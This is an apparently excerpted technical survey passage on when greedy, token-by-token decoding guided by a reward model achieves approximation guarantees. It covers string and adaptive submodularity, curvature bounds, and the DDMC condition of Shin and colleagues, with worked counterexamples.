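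Streeter and Golovin (2008), in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, note that guaranteeing any fraction of the best value above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, so greedy choice is about as good as an efficient method can be in the worst case. Greedy choice also tolerates imperfect picks. Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian (2010), in *Maximizing Sequence-Submodular Functions and its Application to Online Advertising*, show that if every pick gains at least a fraction α of the largest available gain, the result is at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best value, or 59% for α = 0.9 and 39% for α = 0.5. If the picks instead fall short of the largest gain by fixed amounts, Streeter and Golovin show that the guarantee drops by at most the sum of those amounts, so the errors don't compound.

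The theorem assumes that any K items can be chosen together. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example without this assumption, where one item is worth 1.01 but can be combined only with a worthless one, while four others are worth 1 each and can all be combined. Greedy choice takes the first item and ends with 1.01 instead of 4, even though the values add up. Adding more items worth 1 to the second group makes the ratio of the greedy total to the best total as small as we like. Text has many restrictions of this kind, because each token limits what can sensibly follow.

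### From sets to text

In a response, order matters and tokens can repeat. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints*, therefore work with a function f that gives a value to every string. Write M ⊕ N for the string M followed by the string N. They call f string submodular if it meets two conditions. Appending text never lowers the value, so f(M ⊕ N) ≥ f(M). And if M is a prefix of N, any token a adds at least as much after M as after N:

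f(M ⊕ a) − f(M) ≥ f(N ⊕ a) − f(N)

Most of the proof carries over. Let G_i now be the first i tokens that greedy choice writes, and append the whole best response O to it, one token at a time. Each token of O adds no more than it would have added directly after G_i, and the next greedy token adds at least as much as that. So

f(G_i ⊕ O) − f(G_i) ≤ K · [ f(G_{i+1}) − f(G_i) ]

With sets, the next step was automatic. The combined set contains O, so it is worth at least f(O). With strings, the first condition says only that G_i ⊕ O is worth at least as much as its opening, G_i. It says nothing about how G_i ⊕ O compares with O. The proof needs a further assumption:

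f(G_i ⊕ O) ≥ f(O) for every i from 1 to K − 1

Placing the greedy text in front of the best response must not reduce that response's value. If this holds, the rest of the argument and the bound are unchanged. Streeter and Golovin, whose sequence version came first, assume that no string loses value when another is placed before it. Zhang and colleagues need this only for the greedy openings and the best response. Alaei and colleagues assume that deleting tokens from anywhere in a sequence never raises its value, which includes deleting the opening.

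For a language model, the assumption means that appending the full ideal response to whatever the model has already written must produce a text at least as good as the ideal response alone. This is plausible if the reward counts how many useful facts a response mentions. It is much less plausible for a yes-or-no question, because if greedy choice has opened with "No" and the ideal response starts with "Yes", the combined text contradicts itself. The model also cannot recover from a poor opening once it has produced an end-of-sequence token.

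Without recoverability, diminishing returns guarantee very little. Suppose a response has room for ten sentences. Each ordinary sentence adds 0.1 and a sign-off adds 0.11, but nothing after the sign-off counts. No sentence gains value as the text grows, so this reward is string submodular. Greedy choice picks the sign-off first and scores 0.11, while nine ordinary sentences followed by the sign-off score 1.01. The ratio is 11%, and it falls as the length limit K rises. It can't fall below 1/K, because under diminishing returns a response is worth at most the sum of what its tokens are worth alone, and the first greedy token is worth at least as much as any of them.

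The text G_i ⊕ O is also longer than the length limit, so the assumption concerns responses that the model could never give. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2015), in *Bounding the Greedy Strategy in Finite-Horizon String Optimization*, replace it with a condition on strings of at most K tokens. Take the best response, swap its first i tokens for the first i greedy ones, and keep the rest. The spliced text must be worth at least

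(i/K) · f(G_i) + (1 − i/K) · f(O)

This condition could hold for a list of separate points, where any item can follow any other. In ordinary prose, attaching the second half of one answer to the first half of another usually produces nonsense, so the condition is not much easier to meet.

### Two definitions that agree for sets but not for strings

For sets, defining diminishing returns for single items is equivalent to defining it for groups of items. Zhang and colleagues say that the same is true of strings, by an easy induction. But Sallam, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Sequence Submodular Maximization*, found a counterexample with three items, v₁, v₂ and v₃, none of which may appear twice.

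A sequence that starts with v₂ has value 1.2, and later items add nothing. If v₁ comes first, it adds 0.2, and v₂ and v₃ then add 1 each. Appending the pair v₂, v₃ therefore adds 1.2 to an empty sequence but 2 to a sequence that already contains v₁. The pair adds more to the longer sequence, even though no single item does. The induction fails at the second item of the pair, where v₃ follows either "v₂" or "v₁ v₂". Neither of these is a prefix of the other, so the condition on single items doesn't cover this comparison.

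The greedy guarantee still holds because its proof only appends single tokens to G_i. In this example, though, greedy choice opens with v₂ and ends with 1.2 out of a possible 2.2, or 55%, less than the 70% the theorem guarantees for three picks. The theorem doesn't apply because v₂ is an unrecoverable opening. Sallam and colleagues needed the stronger definition for a different problem, choosing a sequence that keeps much of its value after someone removes part of it.

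Definitions of submodularity for sequences also differ in which sequences they compare. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms are Generally Good* (2021) ranks three of them. The strongest covers insertions in the middle of a sequence. A weaker one covers only additions at the end, but compares a sequence with any longer one that contains its items in the same order, as Alaei and colleagues do. The weakest compares a sequence only with its own extensions, as Zhang and colleagues do. Stepwise steering only adds to the end of the text, so the weakest definition is enough for the greedy bound.

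### Curvature

The 63% is a worst case, and greedy choice does better when gains shrink only slightly. If each item's gain stays the same whatever else we choose, picking the K items with the largest gains is optimal. Curvature measures where a problem lies between these extremes.

For strings, Zhang and colleagues define several kinds of curvature. Backward curvature measures how much value a string N loses when the best response follows it:

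c = the largest value, over strings N of up to K tokens, of 1 − [ f(N ⊕ O) − f(O) ] / f(N)

It is 0 if every opening keeps its full value in front of O, and 1 if some opening adds nothing there. It exceeds 1 if some opening makes the combined text worth less than O alone. For a string submodular function, greedy choice reaches at least

(1/c) · [ 1 − (1 − c/K)^K ]

of the best value, which is more than (1 − e^(−c))/c. That is 79% for c = 0.5 and 63% for c = 1. Recoverability is no longer a separate assumption, because the bound simply gets worse as c rises above 1: 43% for c = 2 and 20% for c = 5. In the sign-off example, c is 9.2 and the formula gives 10.9%, which is exactly what greedy choice achieves.

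Forward curvature is the largest fraction of a token's stand-alone value that can be lost when the token comes later. If no token loses more than 10%, choosing tokens greedily gets at least 90% of the best value.

A third measure, h, is the largest factor by which a token's gain can change when one other token comes just before it. Under diminishing returns, h is at most 1. If gains can grow (h > 1) but openings are recoverable, the bound still holds with 1/K replaced by 1/(1 + h + h² + … + h^(K−1)). However, this sum grows exponentially with length. For h = 1.1, the guarantee is 48% for ten tokens, 4% for fifty and less than 0.1% for a hundred. Greedy choice may do far better on a particular problem, but if tokens make each other even slightly more valuable, the guarantee is useless at the length of an ordinary answer.

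### Which rewards come close

The conditions fit best when a response must cover several points in separate sentences. Suppose each step adds a whole sentence and the reward is the number of distinct points made. Repeating a point adds no reward, so gains shrink as the response grows. A weak opening sentence wastes space but doesn't cancel later points, so the response can recover. Greedy selection then covers at least 63% as many points as the best selection of the same number of sentences.

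Sentences differ in length, and under a token limit, long ones leave less room for others. When options use different amounts of a limited resource, Streeter and Golovin choose the one with the largest gain per unit used. By this rule, a 10-token sentence that makes one new point comes before a 40-token sentence that makes three. The 63% guarantee holds for any token limit that the chosen sentences fill exactly.

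A list of suggestions of which only one has to work, such as possible fixes for a broken printer, is another good fit. If the list so far succeeds with probability p, an independent suggestion that works with probability q raises the probability of success by (1 − p) · q, which shrinks as p rises. Streeter and Golovin use the same formula for repeated runs of a randomised algorithm. They extend it to the average over several subtasks, each of which may succeed through a different attempt.

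Returns may not diminish when an explanation's chance of success depends on its position. Suppose an explanation would succeed with probability 0.2 as the first sentence but 0.4 as the second. After a different first sentence that succeeds with probability 0.2, it adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, more than the 0.2 it would add if it came first. For a problem of this type with a single task, Liu and colleagues show that gains can't grow if the lowest success probability L and the highest U satisfy L ≥ (1 − L) · U. If every attempt succeeds at least half the time in every position, the full greedy guarantee holds.

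Diminishing returns do not hold even for coverage when the options are single tokens. The first three words of a sentence may make no point and the fourth may complete one, so the gain per token rises within each sentence, although the gain per sentence falls from one sentence to the next.

For other rewards the problem is more serious:

- A formal proof earns nothing until its last step is in place. That step would have been worthless at the start and is worth everything at the end, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.
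- A program that has to pass a whole test suite behaves in the same way. If each function has its own tests and the options are whole functions, the share of tests passed may be closer to coverage.
- Negation changes the worth of the words after it. If a drug is dangerous, "safe" makes a false statement after "The drug is" and a true one after "The drug is not". The second text extends the first, so the gain from "safe" has grown.
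- A strict format can make an opening unrecoverable. If the output must be a valid data file and greedy choice starts with "Sure, here you go", nothing that follows will make the file valid.

### A pair that pays only together

Greedy choice can do badly when tokens are valuable only together. In a small example, there are three tokens and room for two. Tokens a and b are worth 1 together, in either order, but nothing apart. The third token, d, always adds 0.1, so greedy choice picks it first and no longer has room for both a and b.

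| Chosen tokens | Value |
|---|---|
| a alone, or b alone | 0 |
| d alone | 0.1 |
| a and d, or b and d | 0.1 |
| a and b | 1 |

Greedy choice takes the decoy d first because no other token adds value immediately. This leaves only one place, too few for the pair, so the final value is 0.1 and the ratio is 10%. If d is worth 0.001 instead, greedy choice still takes it and the ratio falls to 0.1%. Since d can be worth any positive amount, greedy choice cannot guarantee a ratio above zero for every such problem.

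Token-by-token steering fails in this example because the value lacks diminishing returns: b adds nothing at the start and 1 after a. Order isn't the cause, since the tokens could just as well be items in a set. The mistake is also recoverable given enough room, since adding a token never lowers the value and the decoy followed by the full pair would be worth 1.1. A longer response doesn't help, though, if there is a new decoy for every position. The earlier case of 30 two-way choices is a much larger version of the same problem.

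### A utility for every prefix

The theorem requires a utility, meaning a function that assigns a value to every prefix. A reward given only at the end doesn't qualify, because it leaves the value of unfinished text undefined. If we give unfinished text a value of 0, the reward can have diminishing returns only if every response of more than one token is also worth 0. This is because, under diminishing returns, a response can't be worth more than the sum of what its tokens are worth alone, and that sum would be 0.

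A better candidate is an estimate of the reward to come. In *Guaranteed Bounds for General Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2014) study methods that choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated later rewards. They define the utility of a sequence as the rewards so far plus that estimate, so every such method greedily maximizes its own utility. For a language model with a reward only at the end, the utility of a prefix is its score, and the utility of a finished response is its reward.

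They then prove a bound that assumes neither monotonicity nor diminishing returns. Greedy choice reaches at least A/B of the best value, where A and B come from two sums:

- A adds up the gains of the greedy tokens, each divided by the gain of the first one.
- B adds up the gains of the best response's tokens, each divided by what that token would have gained as an opening.

If the scores are exact best values, the first token already secures the full reward and later tokens add nothing, so A and B are both 1 and greedy choice is optimal. In the example with the decoy, the second token of the pair adds 1 when it follows the first token but 0 when it opens the response, so B is infinite and the bound is 0. In practice, calculating B requires knowing the best response, which is what the search is meant to find, so the bound is useful only where the structure of the problem limits B in advance.

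Liu, Chong and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Bounding Approximate Dynamic Programming Schemes*, extend this approach to actions with random outcomes, a setting for which adaptive submodularity provides a separate theory. They describe a guarantee of 63% as typical and hope eventually to determine how far a system like AlphaGo is from optimal. Their bound requires that the utility never fall as a sequence grows. They argue that this holds whenever no immediate reward is negative, but their argument leaves the estimate of later rewards out of the utility of an unfinished sequence, so it covers only methods that make no such estimate. With an estimate, the utility falls whenever an early score proves too optimistic.

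The value functions from earlier sections can't meet this requirement either, however accurate they are. Under the base model, neither the mean value nor exp(V/β) changes on average from one token to the next, so if some token raises the mean or soft value, another must lower it. The best value can only stay level or fall. All three are therefore sure never to fall only when the choice of token makes no difference. This does no harm when the best values are exact, but the 63% theorem can't provide a fallback guarantee for imperfect estimates of these values.

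One way to score a prefix is with a rollout. A fixed procedure, such as the base model's own greedy decoding, finishes the response, and the reward of that response is the prefix's score. Liu and colleagues show that choosing the highest-scoring token at each step never lowers the score, because the token that the fixed procedure would write next is always among the options. The final response is therefore at least as good as the one the procedure would have written unaided, but this doesn't show that it is close to the best.

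The remaining option is to score prefixes with an ordinary reward model, as ARGS does. This gives every prefix a value, but training on comparisons of finished responses doesn't ensure that gains shrink as the text grows or that a response can recover from a bad opening. Greedy ARGS also adds the base model's log-probability to the reward. Log-probability can only fall as the text grows, so the total score may fall even when the reward rises. Shin and colleagues rely on a property of the utility that involves comparing two texts of equal length rather than a text and its extension.

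## Adaptive submodularity and choices made under uncertainty

The greedy guarantees for sets and strings assume that the chooser knows what each option will add. Often, though, the chooser learns something only after choosing, such as whether a sensor works or how a user answers a question. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the 63% guarantee to such problems, provided that an option's expected gain never grows as observations accumulate. This extension has little relevance to ordinary text generation, where adding a token reveals nothing hidden, but it can matter when a model asks questions, calls tools or picks among sampled blocks.

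### Choosing, observing and choosing again

Each item e has a hidden state, such as whether a sensor works, and choosing the item reveals it. φ denotes the states of all items together, and ψ denotes the observations so far, meaning the chosen items and their states. A known prior gives the probability of every φ. A policy picks the next item based on ψ, so it is a branching plan. The value f(A, φ) depends on the set A of chosen items and on the states, and the goal is to maximize the average value with at most k choices.

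The expected marginal gain of an item e is

Δ(e | ψ) = average of [ f(chosen items plus e, φ) − f(chosen items, φ) ]

over all φ that agree with ψ, weighted by their probabilities given ψ. The function f is adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more.

Suppose we may place two of three sensors, which fail independently, and the value is the number of rooms that working sensors cover.

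| Sensor | Rooms | Chance of working | Gain at the start | Gain if B works | Gain if B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | – | – |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The greedy policy places B first, then adds C if B works or A if B fails, for an average of 3.6 rooms. The best policy starts with A and averages 3.7. The best pair fixed in advance, B and C, averages 3.4, which is worse than the greedy policy because it can't switch to A when B fails.

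No gain in the table rises after an observation. Golovin and Krause prove that this always holds when the items' states are independent and the value is a monotone submodular function of the set of item-state pairs. When states are correlated, a gain can rise. If all sensors share a power supply that works half the time, and each working sensor adds 1, a sensor's expected gain is 0.5 at first but 1 after we see another sensor work. For any fixed φ the values add up, so the expected gain rises only because we learn from the first sensor that the power supply works.

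### The guarantee and its limits

For a function that is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, Golovin and Krause show that ℓ greedy choices earn at least

1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk))

of the average value of the best policy with k choices. Here α is 1 if every choice has the largest expected gain. If the policy only manages 1/α of the largest gain each time, the guarantee weakens just as it does for imperfect picks from a set. Letting an exactly greedy policy choose twice as often as its rival raises the guarantee from 63% to 86%. Fixed shortfalls again do no more than add up, which matters because in practice one estimates gains by averaging over sampled states.

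The proof follows the one for sets. Adaptive monotonicity ensures that running the greedy policy and then the best one is worth at least as much as running the best policy alone. For text, adaptive monotonicity would again be a separate assumption.

A function can be adaptive submodular under one prior and not under another. A moderately wrong prior weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it. If the assumed probability of every φ is between half and twice the true one, the policy is still approximately greedy with α = 4, which guarantees 22% of the optimal expected value.

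*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) shows that capping the value at a constant can break adaptive submodularity, although Golovin and Krause state that capping preserves it. For example, suppose an item is worth 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a second, worthless item reveals whether the first is worth exactly 1. The first item's expected gain is 1 before and after this is revealed, whatever the answer. If the value is capped at 1, the expected gain starts at 0.75 and rises to 1 once we learn that the item is worth exactly 1. A reward that stops rising once a response is good enough is capped in the same way.

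Golovin and Krause prove that, without adaptive submodularity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio much better than one over the number of items, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. This is true even if the values of the items add up for every fixed φ, a problem that would be trivial if the states were known. In their construction, the states of some items encode the location of a treasure in a complicated way. They also exclude problems in which choosing an item changes the hidden states, a restriction that will matter for agents that act on the world.

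### A ratio for partial failures

Greedy choice can fail when the best first step is to ask a clarifying question. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely answers suits a user, and the model has two turns. A suitable answer earns 1. A clarifying question earns nothing, but it reveals which answer is suitable. Greedy choice skips the question, tries two answers and succeeds 20% of the time, while asking first would succeed every time.

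Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure how badly a problem violates the condition. Their adaptive submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value, over observations ψ and policies π with at most k choices, of

[ sum over items v of P(π chooses v | ψ) · Δ(v | ψ) ] / Δ(π | ψ)

where Δ(π | ψ) is the expected gain from running the whole policy after ψ. The numerator credits each item with its gain at the outset, before the policy has learned anything further. A low ratio means that the policy's value comes mostly from combinations or from information gathered along the way. Fujii and Sakaue prove that γ equals 1 for all ψ and k exactly when f is adaptive submodular. For any adaptive monotone f, ℓ greedy choices earn at least 1 − e^(−γℓ/k) of the best value.

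In the example, the policy that asks first always chooses the question, which has a gain of 0. It chooses each answer a tenth of the time, with a gain of 0.1. The numerator is 0.1 and the policy's total gain is 1, so γ is 0.1. The guarantee is 9.5%, and greedy choice gets 20%.

An earlier attempt at such a ratio used fixed sets of items instead of policies, but Fujii and Sakaue show that it can't support a guarantee. In the clarifying question example, a question and an answer fixed in advance together gain exactly the sum of what each gains alone. The ratio for fixed sets is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though greedy choice fails four times out of five.

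The guarantee can also be far below the greedy policy's actual performance. If the model has ten turns and no clarifying question, the greedy policy tries the answers one by one and always finds the right one. But each failure makes the remaining answers more likely to be right, which lowers γ to 0.55 and the guarantee to 42%. For independent states, Fujii and Sakaue show that γ is at least the smallest ordinary submodularity ratio over all fixed φ. Computing the ordinary ratio doesn't require a search over policies, because it compares the separate gains of several items with their joint gain.

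### When order matters

These results treat the choices as a set. *Adaptive Sequence Submodularity* (Mitrovic, Kazemi and colleagues, 2019) accounts for order by using a graph whose nodes are items. An arrow from one item to another represents the extra value of choosing them in that order, and a loop from an item to itself represents its value alone. In the paper's example, seeing the first *The Lord of the Rings* film before the second makes both more rewarding. The viewer's reaction to a film determines the states of the arrows that start from that film.

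Their policy chooses arrows, not items. At each step it takes the arrow with the largest expected gain and appends whichever of its two items the sequence still lacks. It can therefore pick a pair that pays only together, where choosing single items would take the decoy. The guarantee is

γ / (2d + γ)

of the best policy's value. The constant d is the largest number of arrows that point to one item, counting its loop. The constant γ is a relative of Fujii and Sakaue's ratio, defined on arrows, and equals 1 when the arrows have diminishing expected gains. For the three films, d is 3 and Mitrovic and colleagues show that γ is at most 0.5, so the guarantee is at most 7.7%.

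For text, d is the main obstacle. If each of 100 candidate sentences can affect the value of every other, d is 100 and the guarantee is about 0.5% even with γ = 1. Mitrovic and colleagues argue that any guarantee probably has to depend on the graph in some way, because one that didn't would contradict a widely believed conjecture about computation. They also allow links among up to r items, which changes the 2 in the formula to r. A proof that gains value only after 30 correct steps would need a link among 30 items, and scoring such links amounts to searching over whole responses.

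Order can also matter because the process may stop early. In *Adaptive Cascade Submodular Maximization*, Tang and Yuan (2020) give each item a probability that the user will continue to another item. Plain greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly here, as in the earlier sign-off example. Their algorithm accounts for these probabilities and guarantees at least 12% of the best value.

### What is hidden when a model writes

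In ordinary generation, the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix. This holds even when the token is sampled, because the randomness is in the choice and not in a hidden fact about the world. The reward model's errors are hidden, but generating more text doesn't reveal them. A policy therefore has no new information to react to, and adaptive submodularity reduces to ordinary diminishing returns for sets, which don't capture word order.

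Three other settings do have hidden states:

| Setting | Item | Hidden state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preference is unknown | A question to the user | The answer the user would give | The answer |
| A tool or person replies between steps | A tool call or message | The result or reply it would bring | That result or reply |
| The model samples whole blocks | One more draw | The block's text and score | The block, once scored |

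Searches of papers published since 2024 found no theorem that a learned reward for language-model text is adaptive submodular. The closest results assume diminishing returns or prove them for something other than text. For example, *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) greedily selects a small set of sampling settings, such as temperatures, so that the best setting in the set for each prompt earns a high reward. This objective has diminishing returns, but over sets of sampling settings rather than tokens.

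### Learning what a user wants

*VISTA* (2026) describes a system that asks a user survey questions one at a time, updates its estimate of the user's values after each answer, and then uses the estimate to steer a language model. It picks the question expected to be most informative about the answers it is meant to predict. This avoids the problem in the clarifying-question example, because informative questions now score well.

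Whether the gains diminish depends on how one measures information. Suppose one user in ten programs, half of them in Python and half in R. Asking which language a user programs in, if any, resolves 0.57 bits of uncertainty on average. If the user has already said that they program, the same question resolves a full bit. Its information gain has grown, so information gain is not adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause instead add up the original probability of the hypotheses that an answer rules out, and they prove that this measure is adaptive submodular as long as answers contain no errors. In the example, the question's average gain by this measure falls from 0.185 to 0.05 once the user has said that they program.

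People's answers contain errors, and *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that greedily maximising information gain can then perform poorly. *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) gives a more favourable bound that depends on how clearly the noisy answers separate the possibilities. If the answers separate the possibilities too weakly, greedy choice fails to pick informative questions.

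Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on past questions and answers, then used its predictions to choose questions for new people. They prove that greedy choice obtains at least 63% of the best information gain if the gain is submodular, which they acknowledge is "not guaranteed in practice". As evidence that it is, they cite the model's uncertainty, which falls quickly at first and then levels off. This is weak support, because greedy choice takes the most informative question first, so uncertainty would level off even if the questions had no effect on one another's gains.

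Their theorem also compares fixed sets of questions, although the method adapts to each answer. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption for choosing both the questions and the respondents in a survey, and its theorem compares sets too.

In experiments, greedy choice has sometimes done slightly worse than planning ahead. Wang and colleagues found that simulating several questions ahead beat greedy choice for every group of target questions they tested. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, planning ahead made almost no difference overall. With 10% of respondents questioned per round, prediction accuracy was 48.8% with greedy choice and 48.5% with planning. For the tenth of respondents whose real answers helped most, planning was more accurate (37.2% against 35.6%), but such advantages mostly disappeared or reversed when half of the respondents could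 be questioned.

Diminishing expected gains are therefore plausible for simple questions about separate preferences, at least with a suitable measure, but less plausible when one answer makes a follow-up question useful. A model that asks several questions at once also can't use the answer to one when choosing the next. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that choosing in batches of a fixed size r can worsen the guarantee by a factor of roughly r/log² r, even when the objective is adaptive submodular. If batch sizes adjust to the problem, a slowly growing number of rounds is enough to get close to 63%.

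### Tools and people that reply

Independent searches for useful facts fit the theory well. Each search may succeed or fail, a repeated fact adds nothing, and the result of a search exists whether or not the model runs it. If the reward counts distinct facts and the results are independent, the sensor theorem applies directly.

Diagnosis is harder because tests can complement each other. Suppose a program crashes only when two settings match, and each is on or off with equal probability. Checking one setting leaves the chance of a match at one half, so it provides no information about the crash, but checking both reveals whether the settings match. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that a natural greedy objective can do arbitrarily badly when tests complement each other in this way.

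An objective called EC² avoids the problem by giving credit for partial progress. It links every two hypotheses that lead to different conclusions, and a test earns credit for each link it cuts by ruling out either end. The two settings have four combinations, and linking each of the two that match to each of the two that don't makes four links. Checking one setting rules out two combinations and cuts three links, and checking the other cuts the last. The gains are now 3 and then 1, so they diminish, and the first check is worth making under greedy choice. EC² is adaptive submodular in general, which makes it a useful score for choosing tests even though it isn't the final reward.

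Many tool calls don't satisfy adaptive submodularity. If an agent must find a file before opening it, trying to open it first gains nothing. Editing a program changes the results of later tests, and a tactless message can change how a person answers everything that follows, so both violate the assumption that the hidden states stay fixed. For such actions, expected gains are unlikely to diminish unless the score is designed to reward intermediate steps.

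### Drawing another block

When a method draws several candidates for one block and keeps the best, the value after each draw is the highest score so far. If the draws are independent and the scores are never negative, this value is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, since a draw adds less when the current best is already high. The same theory covers best-of-N. If all draws come from the same distribution, there is nothing for a greedy rule to choose between, but if several prompts or models share a limited number of draws, the rule can choose which to sample next. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) trains a predictor of how much reward further samples will add on each problem and uses it to allocate samples across problems.

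Uncertainty about the prompt's difficulty can break adaptive submodularity when scores are graded. It does no harm when the reward is pass-or-fail, because each failure makes the prompt look harder and a success leaves nothing to gain. Suppose scores are graded and a prompt is equally likely to be hard, so that every draw scores 0, or easy, so that each draw scores 0.1 or 1 with equal probability. The first draw has an expected gain of 0.275. If it scores 0.1, the prompt must be easy, and the expected gain of the next draw rises to 0.45.

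The argument also covers only one block at a time. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) builds a response from successive blocks and divides a fixed sampling budget unevenly among them. Keeping one block changes which texts the model is likely to sample for the next, so the choice alters the hidden states. An attractive first block can lead to a poor ending, and diminishing returns within each block do not prevent this.

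### Estimating the ratio for a given reward

One could estimate how close a particular reward comes to adaptive submodularity by measuring gains, which requires a value for unfinished work. That value could be the reward of the answer the model would give if it had to stop now. The clarifying question then gains 0.9, because it raises the best available answer's chance of being suitable from 10% to 100%, and greedy selection would put it first.

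The measurement would start from many partial histories. For each history ψ, a simulator samples possible replies to each available option v and averages the change in value to estimate Δ(v | ψ). It then repeatedly runs a policy that plans k steps ahead from ψ, recording the policy's average total gain and how often it chooses each option. Multiplying each option's frequency by its estimated Δ(v | ψ), summing the products and dividing by the average total gain gives one value of Fujii and Sakaue's fraction.

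The true ratio is the minimum over all histories and policies, so each measured value is an upper bound, apart from sampling error. If one measured value were 0.2, the theorem would guarantee at most 18% of the optimum for that reward. High values would be encouraging but wouldn't establish a guarantee, because some untested policy might do much better by combining options. The smallest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low, so the worst cases need to be measured again with fresh samples.

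Survey data in which each person has answered every candidate question would suit this test, since the replies are already on record. For tools, *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) comes close to the required measurement. It scores each tool by how much the likelihood of a recorded output falls when only that tool is missing, and it bounds the resulting error by how strongly the tools affect one another's contributions. This score measures a tool's gain when all the others are present, but estimating the ratio also requires its gain when few or no others are. Comparing the two gains shows whether tools substitute for one another or work only in combination.

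## A distance condition proposed for language model decoding

Shin and colleagues propose an alternative to submodularity, which requires that adding the same token to two equally long texts never increases the difference in their utility. They call this condition "diminishing distance with more commons", or DDMC, and state that it makes greedy choice almost optimal, whereas submodularity guarantees only 63% of the optimal utility. But their proof has a gap, and small counterexamples show that greedy choice can return the worst possible response even when DDMC holds.

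### Learning from one score per response

The condition comes from a type of learning problem called a bandit, in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. In the tokenized version, each of T rounds starts with a user's query. The decision maker writes a response y token by token, without revising, and then sees a single noisy score whose expected value is the utility u(y). The aim is for the regret, the total shortfall from the best responses, to grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

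Shin and colleagues study two versions. In the linear bandit, the query changes each round, and the utility is a weighted sum of the d numbers in an embedding of the query and response. The weights, θ, are unknown but the same in every round. In the multi-armed bandit, the query never changes, and the utility needn't be linear.

Both problems are hopeless without further structure. For the linear version, suppose there are two tokens and responses have length L. For each query, one randomly placed response earns 1, the response that differs from it only in the last token earns slightly less, and everything else earns 0, including unfinished text. Earlier rounds then give no clue to where the next good response is, and neither do the prefixes, so a method that chooses token by token can only guess. Shin and colleagues put the regret at order T(1 − 1/2^(L−2)) or more, which for 30 tokens is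 nearly all of the available reward. (A learner free to compute the embeddings of all 2^L responses before choosing could presumably get around this by exhaustive search.)

In the multi-armed version, the payoffs of different responses can be unrelated, so the decision maker has to try each response. With n tokens to choose from, the regret is at least of order √(n^L · T), or T if T is smaller.

### What DDMC requires

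For any two different texts y and z of equal length, and any token τ,

| u(y, τ) − u(z, τ) | ≤ | u(y) − u(z) |

The condition requires that if one draft is 0.3 better than another, adding the same token to both leaves them at most 0.3 apart. Shin and colleagues argue that two outputs with the same ending should give the user similar experiences. Their lay summary describes the assumption as "similar tokens lead to similar outcomes", but the formula is about adding identical tokens to any two texts, however dissimilar.

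The condition is most demanding when two equally long texts have the same utility, because they must then have equal utility after any shared continuation. If "It is always" and "It is never" are equally useful so far, they must remain equally useful after "safe" is added to both, even if one resulting sentence is true and the other false. Under DDMC, a text's later utility therefore depends only on its length, its current utility and what is added to it.

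The condition rules out most rewards given only at the end. If all unfinished text has utility 0, any two prefixes of equal length must earn the same reward when the end-of-sequence token is added, so the reward can depend only on length. For the multi-armed bandit, Shin and colleagues avoid this restriction with a variant that defines the utility of a prefix as the reward for stopping there. The variant still excludes the earlier case of 30 two-way choices, because every response stopped early earns 0 but finished responses don't all earn the same reward.

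DDMC differs from submodularity in two ways: it limits the distance between two utilities instead of the gain from a token, and it compares texts of equal length instead of a text and its extension. Shin and colleagues note that neither condition implies the other, and simple examples confirm this. Suppose the utility is the number of distinct points a text makes, which is the standard example of diminishing returns. Two opening sentences that make different points have equal utility, but if the next sentence repeats the point made in the first text, it adds nothing to that text and a new point to the other. The gap grows from 0 to 1, so DDMC fails. A utility equal to the square of the text's length satisfies DDMC, because texts of equal length always tie, but it is not submodular, because its gains grow with every token.

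A utility that adds up a fixed value for each token, regardless of context, satisfies both conditions. DDMC also excludes two earlier cases in which greedy choice did badly, the premature sign-off and the decoy that kept out a valuable pair. In the sign-off case, the first sentences differ by 0.01, but the gap grows to 0.09 after another ordinary sentence.

### The two algorithms

For the linear bandit, the algorithm EOFUL tracks which values of θ are plausible given the scores so far. At each step it picks the token that gives the extended prefix the highest utility under the most favorable plausible θ, so it tries options it is still unsure about. The stated regret is of order cL√(dT log T). The constant c limits the uncertainty in a prefix's utility relative to the uncertainty in the whole response's utility, and in a simulation c never exceeded 1.25.

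GreedyETC, the algorithm for the multi-armed bandit setting, chooses the response one token at a time. At each position, it tries every token, ends the response right after it, submits the result many times, and keeps the token with the best average score. The theorem gives a regret of order nLT^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3). The abstract has √(T^(2/3)) instead, which appears to be a mistake.

### The theorem about greedy choice

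Theorem 5.1 leaves out the learning and assumes that the utility is known. Under the theorem, greedy choice is a (1 − ε)-approximation for any monotone utility satisfying DDMC, where ε is the "single-level deviation", which Shin and colleagues assume to be small. In the proof, ε bounds the gap between the utilities of the greedy text and the best text at the first token where they differ. The proof is meant to show that greedy choice falls short of the best response's utility by at most ε, which gives the stated ratio if the best response has a utility of at least 1.

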